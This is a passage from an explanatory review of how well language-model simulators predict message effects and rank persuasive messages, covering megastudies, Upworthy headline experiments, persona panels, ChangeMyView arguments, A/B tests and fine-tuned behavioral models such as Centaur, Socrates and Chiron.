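Campaigns often want to know which people a message works on. This requires predicting an interaction, where the message's effect depends on something else, such as the recipient's age. Simulators are worse at this. The working paper found that GPT-4 only weakly predicted differences in effects between demographic groups. Cui's models replicated 46% to 63% of interactions, and the models in the marketing test reproduced 6 of 22.

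Part of the problem is that the human data are a poor benchmark for differences in treatment effects between groups. If half the participants are young and half are old, the difference between the two groups' treatment effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. The difference is also often smaller than the overall effect.

A simulator can be fairly accurate for young and old people separately and still be wrong about which group a message affects more. Bickley reports that GPT-4 performed broadly well across demographic groups, with somewhat higher accuracy for white and Republican samples.

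In one of the original studies that Yeykelis and colleagues simulated with personas, people preferred a camera if its maker had developed it with a university. The personas reproduced this preference, so the team tried other audiences. The effect disappeared for personas aged 18 to 22, for those aged 65 to 80 and for those in the rural Deep South, but persisted for experts in photography. The team had no human results for these audiences, and predictions of this kind have the worst record. They are still tempting to believe because it is easy to invent a reason for each one (older people might worry about operating a complicated camera).

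### Why similar treatments are harder to tell apart

A megastudy is one large experiment that compares many interventions aimed at the same outcome, such as a dozen reminders to get vaccinated. It is a better model of message testing than a collection of unrelated experiments. The working paper covered nine megastudies with 346 effects. Predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.47 in survey megastudies and 0.27 in field megastudies. The *Nature* version expanded the set to 15 megastudies with 606 effects and again found lower correlations than in the main archive.

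The drop doesn't require the simulator to have become any worse. Suppose each prediction equals the true effect plus an unrelated error. If the true effects have a standard deviation of $s$ and the errors have a standard deviation of $e$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

With errors of 3 points and true effects that vary by 5 points, the correlation is 0.86. If the true effects vary by only 1.6 points, as they might when every treatment has the same aim, the same errors give a correlation of 0.47. Noise in the human measurements lowers it further.

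Things can be worse than this formula implies if a pooled correlation comes entirely from differences between topics. Here are three messages on each of three topics, with invented effects in percentage points:

| Topic | Real effects of messages A, B, C | Predicted effects of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A little-known tax rule | 9, 10, 11 | 21, 20, 19 |
| Recycling | 5, 6, 7 | 13, 12, 11 |
| Gun control | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 4, 3 |

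The correlation across all nine messages is 0.93, but the simulator ranks the messages within each topic in reverse order, so a campaign that followed it would choose the worst message every time. There is no evidence that GPT-4 is this bad, since its correlations within megastudies were positive. The example shows only that a correlation of 0.85 across 70 unrelated experiments cannot establish how well a model compares rival messages.

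Field experiments pose further difficulties. People may never open the message, and the outcome is something they do, perhaps weeks later, after many other influences. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Chen and colleagues in which a model predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with about 78% accuracy. This does not necessarily contradict the low correlation of 0.27, because predicting outcomes across many unrelated experiments is a different task from ranking similar treatments within one.

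Experts also have trouble predicting the results of megastudies. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4's predictions correlated with those results about as well as pooled expert forecasts did. So a team that relies on expert judgment to choose among treatments might lose little by consulting even a mediocre model.

### Realistic answers do not guarantee accurate effects

A model that estimates people's opinions poorly might still compare messages well, because some of its errors cancel. A model can also estimate opinions well but compare messages poorly, and *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) reports a clear case of this. Li and Ji used a climate megastudy in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had received one of 11 interventions or none. The study measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and performance on a task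 in which participants could work to have up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji simulated every participant with three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, and compared the models with two standard regressions fitted to human data.

The language models predicted individual answers nearly as well as the regressions, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale against 23 to 24. Their errors on treatment effects were about twice as large as the regressions' errors, at 8.7 to 9.4 points against 4.3 to 4.4. The true gap in skill is probably wider, because each intervention reached only about 80 people per country. By a rough calculation, chance alone would put even a perfect predictor off by nearly 4 points, so the regressions were close to the best possible score. However, the regressions used human data from the experiment, which isn't available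 before an experiment is run.

Li and Ji's results suggest that tuning a simulator on survey answers can make it much less accurate for testing messages. They chose between prompts by checking them against the answers of people in the control group, as a careful user might. The most accurate prompt on that check included the real answers of six similar participants, but it made estimates of treatment effects worse in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error on tree planting rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Another prompt, which had the model reason from a person's values to their beliefs and norms before answering, improved the estimates in 8 of 9 combinations, but the control-group check did not reliably favor it.

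The models were especially bad at predicting behavior. Among real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and tree planting was only 0.11. With GPT-4o-mini it was 0.39, which overstated how closely behavior follows belief. When Li and Ji removed or reversed the arguments in some of the interventions, the predicted effects on attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but those on tree planting moved inconsistently.

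It isn't clear how much of the error comes from the models tying behavior too closely to belief. The values prompt raised the correlation between the two to 0.75, yet it gave the most accurate treatment effects overall. Telling the models to loosen the connection made their predictions more accurate for some interventions and less accurate for others. Li and Ji tested only lightweight models, and larger ones might do better.

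### Adding predictions to human data

*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026) calls silicon sampling in experiments unreliable and focuses on using predictions alongside human answers. Hullman and colleagues describe a simple approach in which researchers simulate many possible studies and then run the promising ones on people. Inflated effects in the simulations do little harm, because the final estimate comes from the human experiment.

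A more formal method is prediction-powered inference, which Li and Ji recommend where suitable human data exist. Researchers simulate a large group of $N$ people, of whom a smaller number $n$ also answer for real. They then correct the simulated average $\bar f_N$ by the error they observe in the smaller group:

$$\hat\mu = \bar f_N + \left(\bar y_n - \bar f_n\right)$$

Here $\bar y_n$ is the real average in the smaller group and $\bar f_n$ is the simulated average for the same people. The estimated treatment effect is the treatment group's estimate minus the control group's. If the smaller group is a random sample, a consistent bias in the simulator cancels out.

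The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individuals' answers. With the best weighting and a very large simulated group, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between simulated and real answers. A correlation of 0.6 would cut the variance by 36%. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.2 for digital twins, which would cut it by about 4%, making an experiment with 1,000 people about as precise as an ordinary one with 1,040.

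## Can a simulator tell which of two messages works better?

Optimizing messages depends on ranking them. The low correlations within megastudies suggest that the order of competing messages is hard to predict, and tests on pairs of messages measure this difficulty more directly. Prompted models correctly pick which of two headlines got more clicks in half to three quarters of cases, and models trained on click records do considerably better. Prompted models do only a little better than guessing when they pick which argument changed someone's mind.

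### How well people do

The usual cheap alternative to an experiment is to ask people how persuasive they find each message. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages that had both such ratings and a measure of actual persuasion. The higher-rated message was more persuasive in 58% of pairs, which O'Keefe found was not significantly different from guessing. Across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between rated and actual persuasiveness was about −0.05.

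This is compatible with a 2007 meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail, in which ratings and persuasion had an average correlation of 0.41, because that correlation is across people and O'Keefe's is across messages. Suppose a smoker who has already set a date to quit rates every antismoking advert highly, while a committed smoker rates them all poorly. Six months later, the first has quit and the second hasn't. The ratings predicted who would quit, and would have done so even if none of the adverts had any effect, but they don't help anyone choose an advert. Digital twins can fail in the same way, by predicting who will support a bus line but not which leaflet would win more support.

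Some researchers are less pessimistic than O'Keefe. In *Examining the Longitudinal Relationship between Perceived and Actual Message Effectiveness*, Ma, Gottfredson O'Shea and colleagues randomly assigned 1,514 US adolescents to watch vaping-prevention adverts or control videos over three weeks. According to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, the adverts that participants rated more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping later. This is evidence that the ratings are related to the adverts' actual effects, but a trial of one campaign's adverts can't show how often ratings would pick the better of two messages.

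The human benchmark is therefore low. A simulator that picked the better message 60% of the time would be about as accurate as people's ratings were on O'Keefe's pairs.

### Headlines with known winners

The largest public test of message ranking uses data from Upworthy, a US website known for its emotive headlines. Upworthy wrote several headlines for an article, showed each to a random share of visitors, and counted the clicks. The Upworthy Research Archive contains more than 32,000 of these experiments. Because of this random assignment, researchers can attribute a difference in clicks to the headline, which is rarely possible with data on real messages.

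Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used tests from January 2013 to April 2015, leaving out about six months in which the archive has a known randomization problem. They compared only headlines that had run with the same article, image and lead paragraph. They used tests from before October 2014 for training and later ones for evaluation. From each later test, they took the pair of headlines with the clearest difference in click rates, provided it was statistically significant, which gave 2,892 pairs.

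They began with Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. Without further training, it was right on 53.7% of the pairs when asked which headline it would click. Jung and An then trained the same model on the click records. In one version, the prompt lists the headlines from one experiment and asks which one readers clicked most. Training pushes the model's probability for each headline toward that headline's share of the click rates:

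$$q_j = \frac{c_j/n_j}{\sum_k c_k/n_k}$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of clicks on headline $j$ and $n_j$ is the number of times visitors saw it. If three headlines had click rates of 1%, 2% and 1%, the model should learn to answer with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. This training raised accuracy on the test pairs to 86.5%.

| Method | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 53.7% |
| Classifier using words and two-word phrases | 69.4% |
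| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown ten similar pairs with their winners | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | 72.1% |
| Classifier using numerical summaries of each headline's meaning | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on shares of click rates | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on counts of views and clicks | 87.4% |

Jung and An preregistered a prediction that training on counts would beat training on shares, but the difference of 0.9 points was too small to confirm it.

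Neither a larger model nor more reasoning makes up for the missing click data. A trained model with 0.6 billion parameters beat Opus 5.5 by 11 points. On a subset of 600 pairs, Opus 5.5 reached only 73.7% with high reasoning effort and a majority vote over five answers. Giving Sonnet the ten similar pairs as examples raised its accuracy from 62.8% to 71.2%, still below the better of the two simple classifiers.

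Upworthy published only the winning headlines, so a model might recognize them from its training data. To test this, Jung and An gave the untuned Qwen3-8B the first half of each of 600 headlines. The model completed one of them word for word and recalled winners no better than losers. Jung and An did not run this check on the Claude models, but recognizing winners would have helped those models, so it can't explain why they did worse.

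An editor shouldn't expect to be right 86.5% of the time, though. That score leaves out about a third of the later experiments, which had no pair with a clear winner. When the trained 8B model had to pick the most-clicked of all the headlines in an experiment (about four on average), it was right 46.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% for guessing. Some of these misses are probably due to noise in the clicks rather than mistakes by the model. The training data also came from thousands of experiments on the same website. When the model was trained on a random quarter of them, its accuracy on the test pairs fell to 77.8%, not far above that of Opus 5.5 without any training on them.

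### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is what people say they would choose, and a revealed preference is what they actually choose. The two can differ, as when people say they dislike clickbait but click on it anyway. Jung and An argue that prompted models reproduce cues associated with stated preferences, and that training the models on clicks corrects this.

The question mark is the clearest example. In the test pairs, headlines with a question mark tended to lose to those without one (the correlation between having a question mark and winning was −0.17). Before training on clicks, Qwen3-8B's choices had a correlation of +0.08 with question marks, so it tended to favor the headlines that readers clicked less. After training, the correlation was almost exactly the same as for readers. Opus 5.5 was in between at −0.07, which is the right direction but less than half the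 real strength.

In one pair of headlines for the same article, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click rate of 1.20%. The other headline, which said that Batman has PTSD but nobody calls him crazy and ended with "What gives?", had a click rate of 0.27%. The untuned Qwen3-8B and Opus 5.5 both chose the Batman headline, while the trained model chose the one with the higher click rate.

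The untuned model still favored questions when asked which headline had the higher click rate, so the preference doesn't arise only because asking a model what it would click invites a statement of taste. The wording of the prompt did affect overall accuracy, and asking for a prediction seems to work better than asking the model to act as a reader. On 2,292 of the pairs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right 68.0% of the time when asked for the higher click rate and 65.5% when asked to choose as a reader. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, the figures were 61.4% and 51.1%.

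Swapping the order of the headlines changed Sonnet's choice in 28% of the pairs, so it is safer to ask in both orders and average the answers.

The argument about stated preferences has a gap, because Jung and An didn't survey any readers. If readers would also say that they prefer questions, the models have learned what people say, but if not, the models are wrong about headlines.

### Likes, news clicks and watch time

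The benefit of training on behavior varied a great deal when Jung and An moved beyond headlines. They compared a prompted Claude Sonnet with a trained 8B model on three other kinds of data:

| Task | Guessing | Prompted Sonnet | Trained 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many or few likes per view, from a video's title and category | 50% | 60.6% | 71.8% |
| The same, with a description of four frames | 50% | 61.7% | 79.1% |
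| Which of up to five news articles a reader opened | 22% | 28.7% | 31.0% |
| The same, with the reader's recent clicks | 22% | 38.1% | 40.2% |
| Which of two videos a viewer watched for longer | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| The same, with the viewer's history | 50% | 59.4% | 56.1% |

Training helped most with predicting likes. On 200 new videos with frame descriptions, the trained model was right 78% of the time and Sonnet 58%. With titles alone, the trained model's lead on the new videos was too uncertain to confirm.

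For news clicks, information about the reader mattered far more than training. Adding a list of recent clicks raised the accuracy of both models by about 9 points, and on 3,000 further cases they were practically tied, at 38.6% for Sonnet and 38.1% for the trained model. For watch time, every method's accuracy was close to chance. A caption may contain very little information about whether someone will keep watching, and training can't make up for that.

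These comparisons are also less clean than the headline tests. A recommendation system chose who saw the news articles and most of the videos, so a model trained on those records may partly learn the system's choices. (The pairs in the watch-time test came from videos inserted at random.)

A simulator could perfectly predict who clicks on an article without predicting whether they finish it, believe it or change their minds. The headline that attracts the most readers may attract those who already agree or are hardest to persuade.

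### A panel of personas against one generic reader

Silicon sampling suggests improving a prompted simulator by replacing its single imagined reader with a varied panel. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested this on 190 Upworthy experiments that each had a clear winner. Ten personas, inspired by the demographics of US social media users at the time, each scored every headline three times for how likely they were to click. For comparison, a generic reader with no described characteristics scored every headline 30 times, so both methods used 30 scores per headline.

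The panel was clearly worse than the generic reader. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the panel picked the most-clicked headline 39.1% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the generic reader. With GPT-4.1, the figures were 42.0% and 61.7%. Picking at random would have succeeded about 30% of the time in a larger, overlapping set of experiments.

Maiorano also reports Kendall's tau, which, without ties, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For GPT-4.1, tau was 0.088 with the panel and 0.345 with the generic reader, so the panel put about 54% of pairs in the right order and the generic reader about 67%.

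With Gemini, the generic reader often failed to distinguish between headlines. In 51 of 188 experiments (27%), it gave every headline the same average score, even after 30 attempts at each headline. It still won, although the success rates above treat these ties as random guesses.

Some of the experiments came from the period when Upworthy's randomization was unreliable. Without them, the generic reader's lead in picking the winner was 11 points for Gemini and 22 for GPT-4.1, although its advantage in ranking all the headlines was no longer statistically clear for Gemini. In an earlier run, Maiorano tried six ways of combining the personas' scores, including medians and votes, and none did as well as the generic reader.

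Maiorano's experiment can't show why a more detailed audience was less accurate, because it doesn't separate the effect of the demographic details from that of role-play. One possibility is that a persona leads the model to rely on stereotypes, such as what a retired teacher might like, and to give too little weight to what makes a headline work on nearly everyone. This would fit the results of Jang and colleagues on surveys, where averaging personas was also less accurate than asking once for the whole distribution.

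There is one exception. On Reddit posts that had reused the same image under different titles, the panel picked the best-liked title 40.3% of the time and the generic reader 30.2%. Those posts were not randomized, and the records don't confirm that Maiorano collected the two sets of scores in the same way, so this is weak evidence for personas. Maiorano tested only one panel, and a better one might win. But anyone selling a panel should have to show that it beats a single generic reader, which is much cheaper to run. (Maiorano has a commercial interest in tools of this kind, which makes the negative result a bit more credible.)

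### When the messages barely differ

The headline tests so far mostly involve clear winners, and even among these, accuracy depends on how much the click rates differ. When Jung and An's pairs are split into thirds by that difference, Opus 5.5 was right on 77.5% of pairs in the third with the largest differences and 67.3% in the third with the smallest. Competent writers with the same aim will often produce messages that perform even more similarly.

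*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) gives an example of this harder case. An A/B test is a randomized comparison of two versions of something, such as a web page. Hut and Masoero, who work at Amazon, simulated 67 past A/B tests of marketing material on a large shopping service. For each test, they built 1,000 simulated customers, matched each one to a real participant, and showed each simulated customer both versions. The outcome was whether the customer clicked.

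The simulation matched the real test on which version did better in 70% of cases, close to the accuracy of Opus 5.5 on headlines. This result is much less impressive than it looks, because always predicting that the new version would win was right in 57% of cases, and the simulator also tended to favor the new version.

The real tests were also noisy. Hut and Masoero estimate that two runs of the same test would agree on the winner only 69% of the time. If a test identifies the true winner with probability $a$, two independent runs agree when both are right or both are wrong:

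$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.69 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \approx 0.81$$

Even a simulator that always picked the true winner would have agreed with the recorded results at most about 81% of the time, and a useless one would have agreed 57% of the time. With 67 comparisons, the standard error is 6 points, so a score of 70% could come from a fairly good simulator or from one with almost no skill. Hut and Masoero also conclude that the agreement is not clear evidence of skill at picking winners.

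Showing each simulated customer both versions, as in the bus example, cut the standard errors by a factor of about 2.4. Accuracy was 65% when each customer saw only one version. The predicted effects were several times too large. A statistical correction greatly reduced this overestimate in the 16 comparisons where Hut and Masoero tried it, but correcting the size of the effects doesn't fix a wrong prediction about which message works better.

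Choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal banners loses few clicks, so a simulator with poor accuracy on close pairs may still be worth using if it reliably rejects the bad drafts. Maiorano's results give some idea of how much a simulator can help. The headline chosen by the generic reader had a click rate 59% of the way from the worst to the best with Gemini and 65% with GPT-4.1, compared with 46% and 47% for the persona panel.

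### Arguments that changed someone's mind

A campaign usually wants to change what people think, not just get them to click. On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta". Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies, where both replies in a pair answered the same post but only one earned a delta. Eight models read the post with one reply at a time and judged whether that reply would change the poster's view.

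Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The models scored between 0.079 (GPT-4o-mini) and 0.178 (GPT-5.5). Exactly half of the replies had earned a delta, so chance agreement is 50%, and these scores mean the models were right 54% to 59% of the time.

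The models erred in both directions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it accepted about 80% of the replies, including most of those that had failed to persuade. When it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it accepted about 20%. Its accuracy was 54% as the poster and 53% as the observer. All eight models accepted fewer replies as observers. A simulated persuasion rate can therefore depend more on how the prompt is framed than on the argument.

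The low agreement may slightly understate how well the models can rank messages. A model's general tendency to accept or reject arguments would cancel out if it saw both replies and chose between them, as in the headline tests. Chen and colleagues asked for a separate judgment of each reply, so their results don't show how well the models would do at a direct comparison.

The researchers also compared which features of a reply persuaded people and which persuaded models playing the original poster. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both. Replies that used more words absent from the original post had higher odds of persuading people (an odds ratio of 1.15) but lower odds of persuading the models (0.91). Confident wording such as "certainly" helped with people and made no clear difference to the models. Words such as "we" and "our" made replies less persuasive to the models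 and made no clear difference to people. A writer who revised an argument to satisfy one of these models might well repeat more of the original post and convince fewer people.

The models gave too little weight to emotion and too much to credibility. Purely emotional replies succeeded 42% of the time with people and 24% with the models. Replies that combined emotion with an appeal to expertise, personal experience or authority succeeded 43% of the time with people and 49% with the models. Both comparisons involve few replies, though. About 1% of the 6,032 replies, or roughly 60, were purely emotional. The models' agreement with people did not clearly differ between posts about facts, values and policy.

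The eight models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so pooling several models would probably not remove these errors.

A delta is an imperfect measure of persuasion. The poster may never have read the reply that failed, or the same person may have persuaded them later in the conversation. A delta can mark a small concession or a complete reversal, and it records what the poster was willing to write in public that day, with no check on what they thought a month later. The replies also weren't assigned at random, so a long reply may have won because its writer knew the subject rather than because it was long. People who invite strangers to change their minds are also not typical voters.

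### Models judging rewritten headlines

Optimization raises a further problem, because the same kind of model may write a message and then predict how well it works. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested this with opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal US news outlet. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite ten headlines to be more acceptable to conservatives. In the first study, the model only replaced emotive words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". Then 176 Republicans rated each headline in either its original or its rewritten form.

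The rewriting had no effect on how much these readers trusted the headlines, how complete they found them, or how open they were to the writer's perspective. Feroz and Kunst also simulated the same participants with six OpenAI models, matching each person's demographics, trust in the media and strength of conservative identity. All six models predicted that the rewriting would have clear effects.

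When 100 other conservatives saw both versions side by side, they rated the originals 63 out of 100 for anti-conservative bias and the rewrites 59. The difference was apparently big enough to notice in a direct comparison but too small to matter to someone reading only one version. A simulated respondent that reacts to every changed word will overstate the value of rewrites like these.

In the second study, o3-mini could also change the framing, for example by turning an accusation into a view that some people hold. Conservatives found the rewritten headlines more trustworthy and more complete, and were more willing to engage with them, while liberals did not react against them. The simulations mostly got the direction of the effects right, but on some outcomes they predicted significantly larger effects than people showed. Three of the models also predicted a backlash among liberals that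 did not occur. All six predicted that the rewriting would work best on people who identified strongly with their political group, but the human data did not show this pattern.

Feroz and Kunst conclude that models overestimate their own effectiveness. But five of the six models were judging text that another model had written, and they overestimated its effectiveness too. This looks more like the familiar problem of simulations predicting effects where people show none than a bias toward their own writing. Either way, a campaign that followed the simulation would have adopted both kinds of rewriting, though only one had any effect.

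Survey ratings like these have limits too. Participants are paid to read a headline, and they rate it seconds later. Their ratings don't measure whether people would notice the headline in a busy feed, remember it the next day or act on it.

*Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared effects on attitudes, intentions and behavior in 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. The relative effectiveness of the messages was very similar for all three outcomes, and intentions were an especially good guide to behavior. Asking people which message is persuasive is barely better than guessing, but showing each person one message at random and then asking what they intend to do appears to be a good guide to which message changes behavior more. When behavior itself is too hard to measure, a simulator meant to choose between messages should therefore learn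 from, and be tested against, these stated intentions.

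## Does training on human behavior make better simulators?

The models that Jung and An trained on clicks chose headlines better than much larger prompted models did, but they had learned from thousands of experiments on the same website. Several teams have more ambitiously trained one model on many different studies, hoping it would predict how people behave in a new one. This usually helps a lot when the new case resembles the training data, but much less otherwise. The reported tests of these general models also don't cover predicting which of two persuasive messages works better, which is what a campaign would want to know.

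### What the training rewards

Most fine-tuned simulators learn by predicting each person's recorded choice. The prompt describes the situation, and sometimes the person, and the model gives a probability to every possible answer. The penalty is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. The penalty is 0.11 when $q$ is 0.9 and 2.30 when $q$ is 0.1, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

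The other method is to train on the whole distribution of a group's answers. Suh and colleagues assembled data for this in 2025. According to Kolluri and colleagues, their collection covers 3,362 survey questions and about 70,000 data points, each recording how a group's answers were distributed. A standard measure of the mismatch between the real shares $p_i$ and the model's probabilities $q_i$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

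$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here is an invented example with three possible answers:

| View of the new bus line | Real share | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Oppose | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Not sure | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Divergence from the real shares | | 0.25 | 0.05 |

For model 1, the sum is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.15) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05), or −0.235 + 0.208 + 0.277 = 0.25. Both models correctly make "support" the most likely answer, so a test that scored only the most likely answer would rate them equally. The divergence is zero when the match is exact and infinite when the model assigns zero probability to an answer that some people give, as Pew's digital twins in effect did on many questions.

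The two methods are more alike than they look. When many people share the same prompt, the average penalty on their individual choices is

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) + H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ depends only on how much people disagree with one another. Training can't change that term, so both methods push the model toward the same probabilities. The practical difference is in the data. Pollsters publish percentages more freely than individual records, but only individual records show how one person's earlier answers relate to the next.

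### Centaur and its 160 experiments

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes it as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, trained further on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Each training example is a transcript of one person's whole session, and training penalizes prediction errors only on the words that record the person's choices. Many of the tasks are repetitive, such as choosing again and again between options with unknown payouts. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than models that psychologists had designed for the specific tasks.

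Most of this success seems to come from the data, since much smaller models can match it. Oh and Gobet trained 14 models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters on the same data. Training lowered the average penalty for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.731 to 0.528, so the typical probability it gave to a person's actual choice rose from about 48% to 59%. Their reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524. Increasing the size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters reduced the penalty by only another 0.019.

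On tasks from Psych-101, all 14 trained models beat the best untrained model in the study, but only three did on 18 experiments from outside that dataset. Larger models also had a much clearer advantage on these new experiments. For message testing, these results matter more than the Psych-101 results, because a new leaflet won't be in the training data either.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, report a more favorable result. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur's fit to human choices improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). The two results are compatible, because a model can improve with training and still do worse than a different, untrained model. Binz and colleagues measure the improvement over the model that Centaur started from, while Oh and Gobet used the best untrained model they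 had as the baseline.

Centaur's tests cover decisions, memory, learning and similar tasks, and they do not include persuasion.

### Does good prediction make it a model of the mind?

The first version of the Centaur paper presented Centaur as a unified model of human cognition. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) note that the published version softens this claim, but argue that even the milder claim is mistaken. In their view, a theory of cognition must propose mechanisms that rule out some results. For example, no serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur could probably learn to reproduce such data as readily as it learned the real data. It also has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in its training set.

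Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring a shared process from a shared result. A plane and a bird both fly, for example, but studying a plane's engines doesn't explain how a bird flies. The researchers also gave general language models information about one well-known decision task, and these models fit people's choices about as well as Centaur did, in some cases with no statistically significant difference.

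Oh and Gobet accept much of this. They don't regard such models as theories of cognition, but suggest using them to estimate how predictable people's behavior is in a given task. Psychologists can then see how much room their own theories have to improve.

A message tester such as the transport office needs a simulator that reliably predicts which leaflet will win more support, including for leaflets, readers and issues that the model has not seen. The office doesn't need to settle whether anything inside the model resembles a voter's thinking.

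Oh and Gobet cite critics who found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they removed the task instructions or left only the person's earlier choices. A model that works this way is continuing a pattern in someone's behavior. It would be useless for testing a leaflet, because the reader has no earlier responses to continue and the prediction has to come from the text.

Oh and Gobet's own tests are more reassuring. In about 30 experiments, they hid what people had seen and what feedback they had received, but kept the sequence of choices. This removed 75.7% of the models' gain from training and left them worse than chance. Shuffling the order of the trials in two experiments made no difference where the trials were independent, but it did where each trial depended on earlier responses, as it should. The small models, at least, seem to use the content of the task, but using the payouts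 in a gambling task is very different from judging an argument about buses.

### Socrates and the problem of unseen conditions

The data used to train Socrates are much closer to message testing. Kolluri and colleagues trained their models on SocSci210, a set of 210 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, averaging about 1,900 participants each. In one experiment, participants read that most Americans face an insecure economic future and then say how worried they are about the economy.

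Kolluri and colleagues trained on 170 of the studies and tested on the other 40. They measured the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the simulated answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the real ones. A distance of 1 is the full length of the scale.

| Source of the predictions | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|
| Answers spread evenly over the scale | 0.203 |
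| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 0.205 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o, shown five real answers to a similar question | 0.161 |
| Socrates (Qwen2.5-14B after training) | 0.151 |
| Random resamples of the human data | 0.125 |

Training reduced the distance by 26%, though the abstract of the version that Kolluri and colleagues published at the conference EMNLP gives 36%. Both figures are less impressive than they sound, because the untrained model did no better than spreading its answers evenly. The comparison with GPT-4o is more informative. On a 7-point scale, the distance was about 1.04 points for GPT-4o and 0.91 for the trained model, which closes nearly half the gap between GPT-4o and the resampled human data. Most of that advantage disappears if GPT-4o gets five real answers as examples.

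Meanwhile, accuracy on individuals fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Training that rewards realistic variety will often lower scores for individual accuracy. Suppose a third of people answer 2, a third answer 4 and a third answer 6. A model that always predicts 4 is off by 1.33 points on average. A model that predicts each answer a third of the time, but can't tell which person will give which answer, is off by 1.78, although it describes the group perfectly.

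Kolluri and colleagues also tried a contrastive method, which raises the probability of a person's real answer relative to another person's answer to the same question. This increased individual accuracy to 74.0% but improved the distribution score less, to 0.181.

The most impressive result is for new conditions within a study. Kolluri and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on three quarters of the conditions and tested it on the rest, and the distance fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063. Message testers have a similar task, since each new message is a new condition with a familiar outcome, but the improvement may not help them compare messages. In the bus example, real support averaged 44 with no leaflet, 46 with leaflet A and 45 with leaflet B. A model trained on the first two groups could correctly predict 45 for leaflet B by averaging them, without using the leaflet's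 text, but it would then predict 45 for every other leaflet too.

Kolluri and colleagues suggest a more encouraging explanation. Models may already predict how a condition changes people's answers but get the baseline answers wrong, and training on a few conditions from the same study may correct the baseline. Comparing predicted and real treatment effects would help to tell these explanations apart, but Kolluri and colleagues did not report that comparison or a test of message ranking.

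Be.FM, which Xie and colleagues released in 2025, draws on personality surveys of 17,667 people, economic games played by 68,790 people, and the titles and abstracts of 2,703 behavioral science papers, according to Kolluri. The surveys measure personality, and the games measure how people share or risk money. Neither compares rival messages, so predicting their results well would not show that the model can predict which message is more persuasive.

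### Chiron and the size of effects

Chiron is the first of these models to be tested directly on experimental effects. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained it jointly to score people on 109 psychological traits, predict answers withheld from a person's records, and reproduce the spread of answers in experiments. For the last task, they used 78 of the experiments that Cui and colleagues had simulated, 63 for training and 15 for testing.

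Published papers rarely include each participant's answers, so Ye and colleagues constructed substitutes. They started with language models' answers in these experiments and changed as few as possible until the averages, spreads and effects matched the published human results. They then trained Chiron on the altered answers. Because the same prompt was paired with many different answers, Chiron learned to vary its responses, which models that are only prompted tend not to do.

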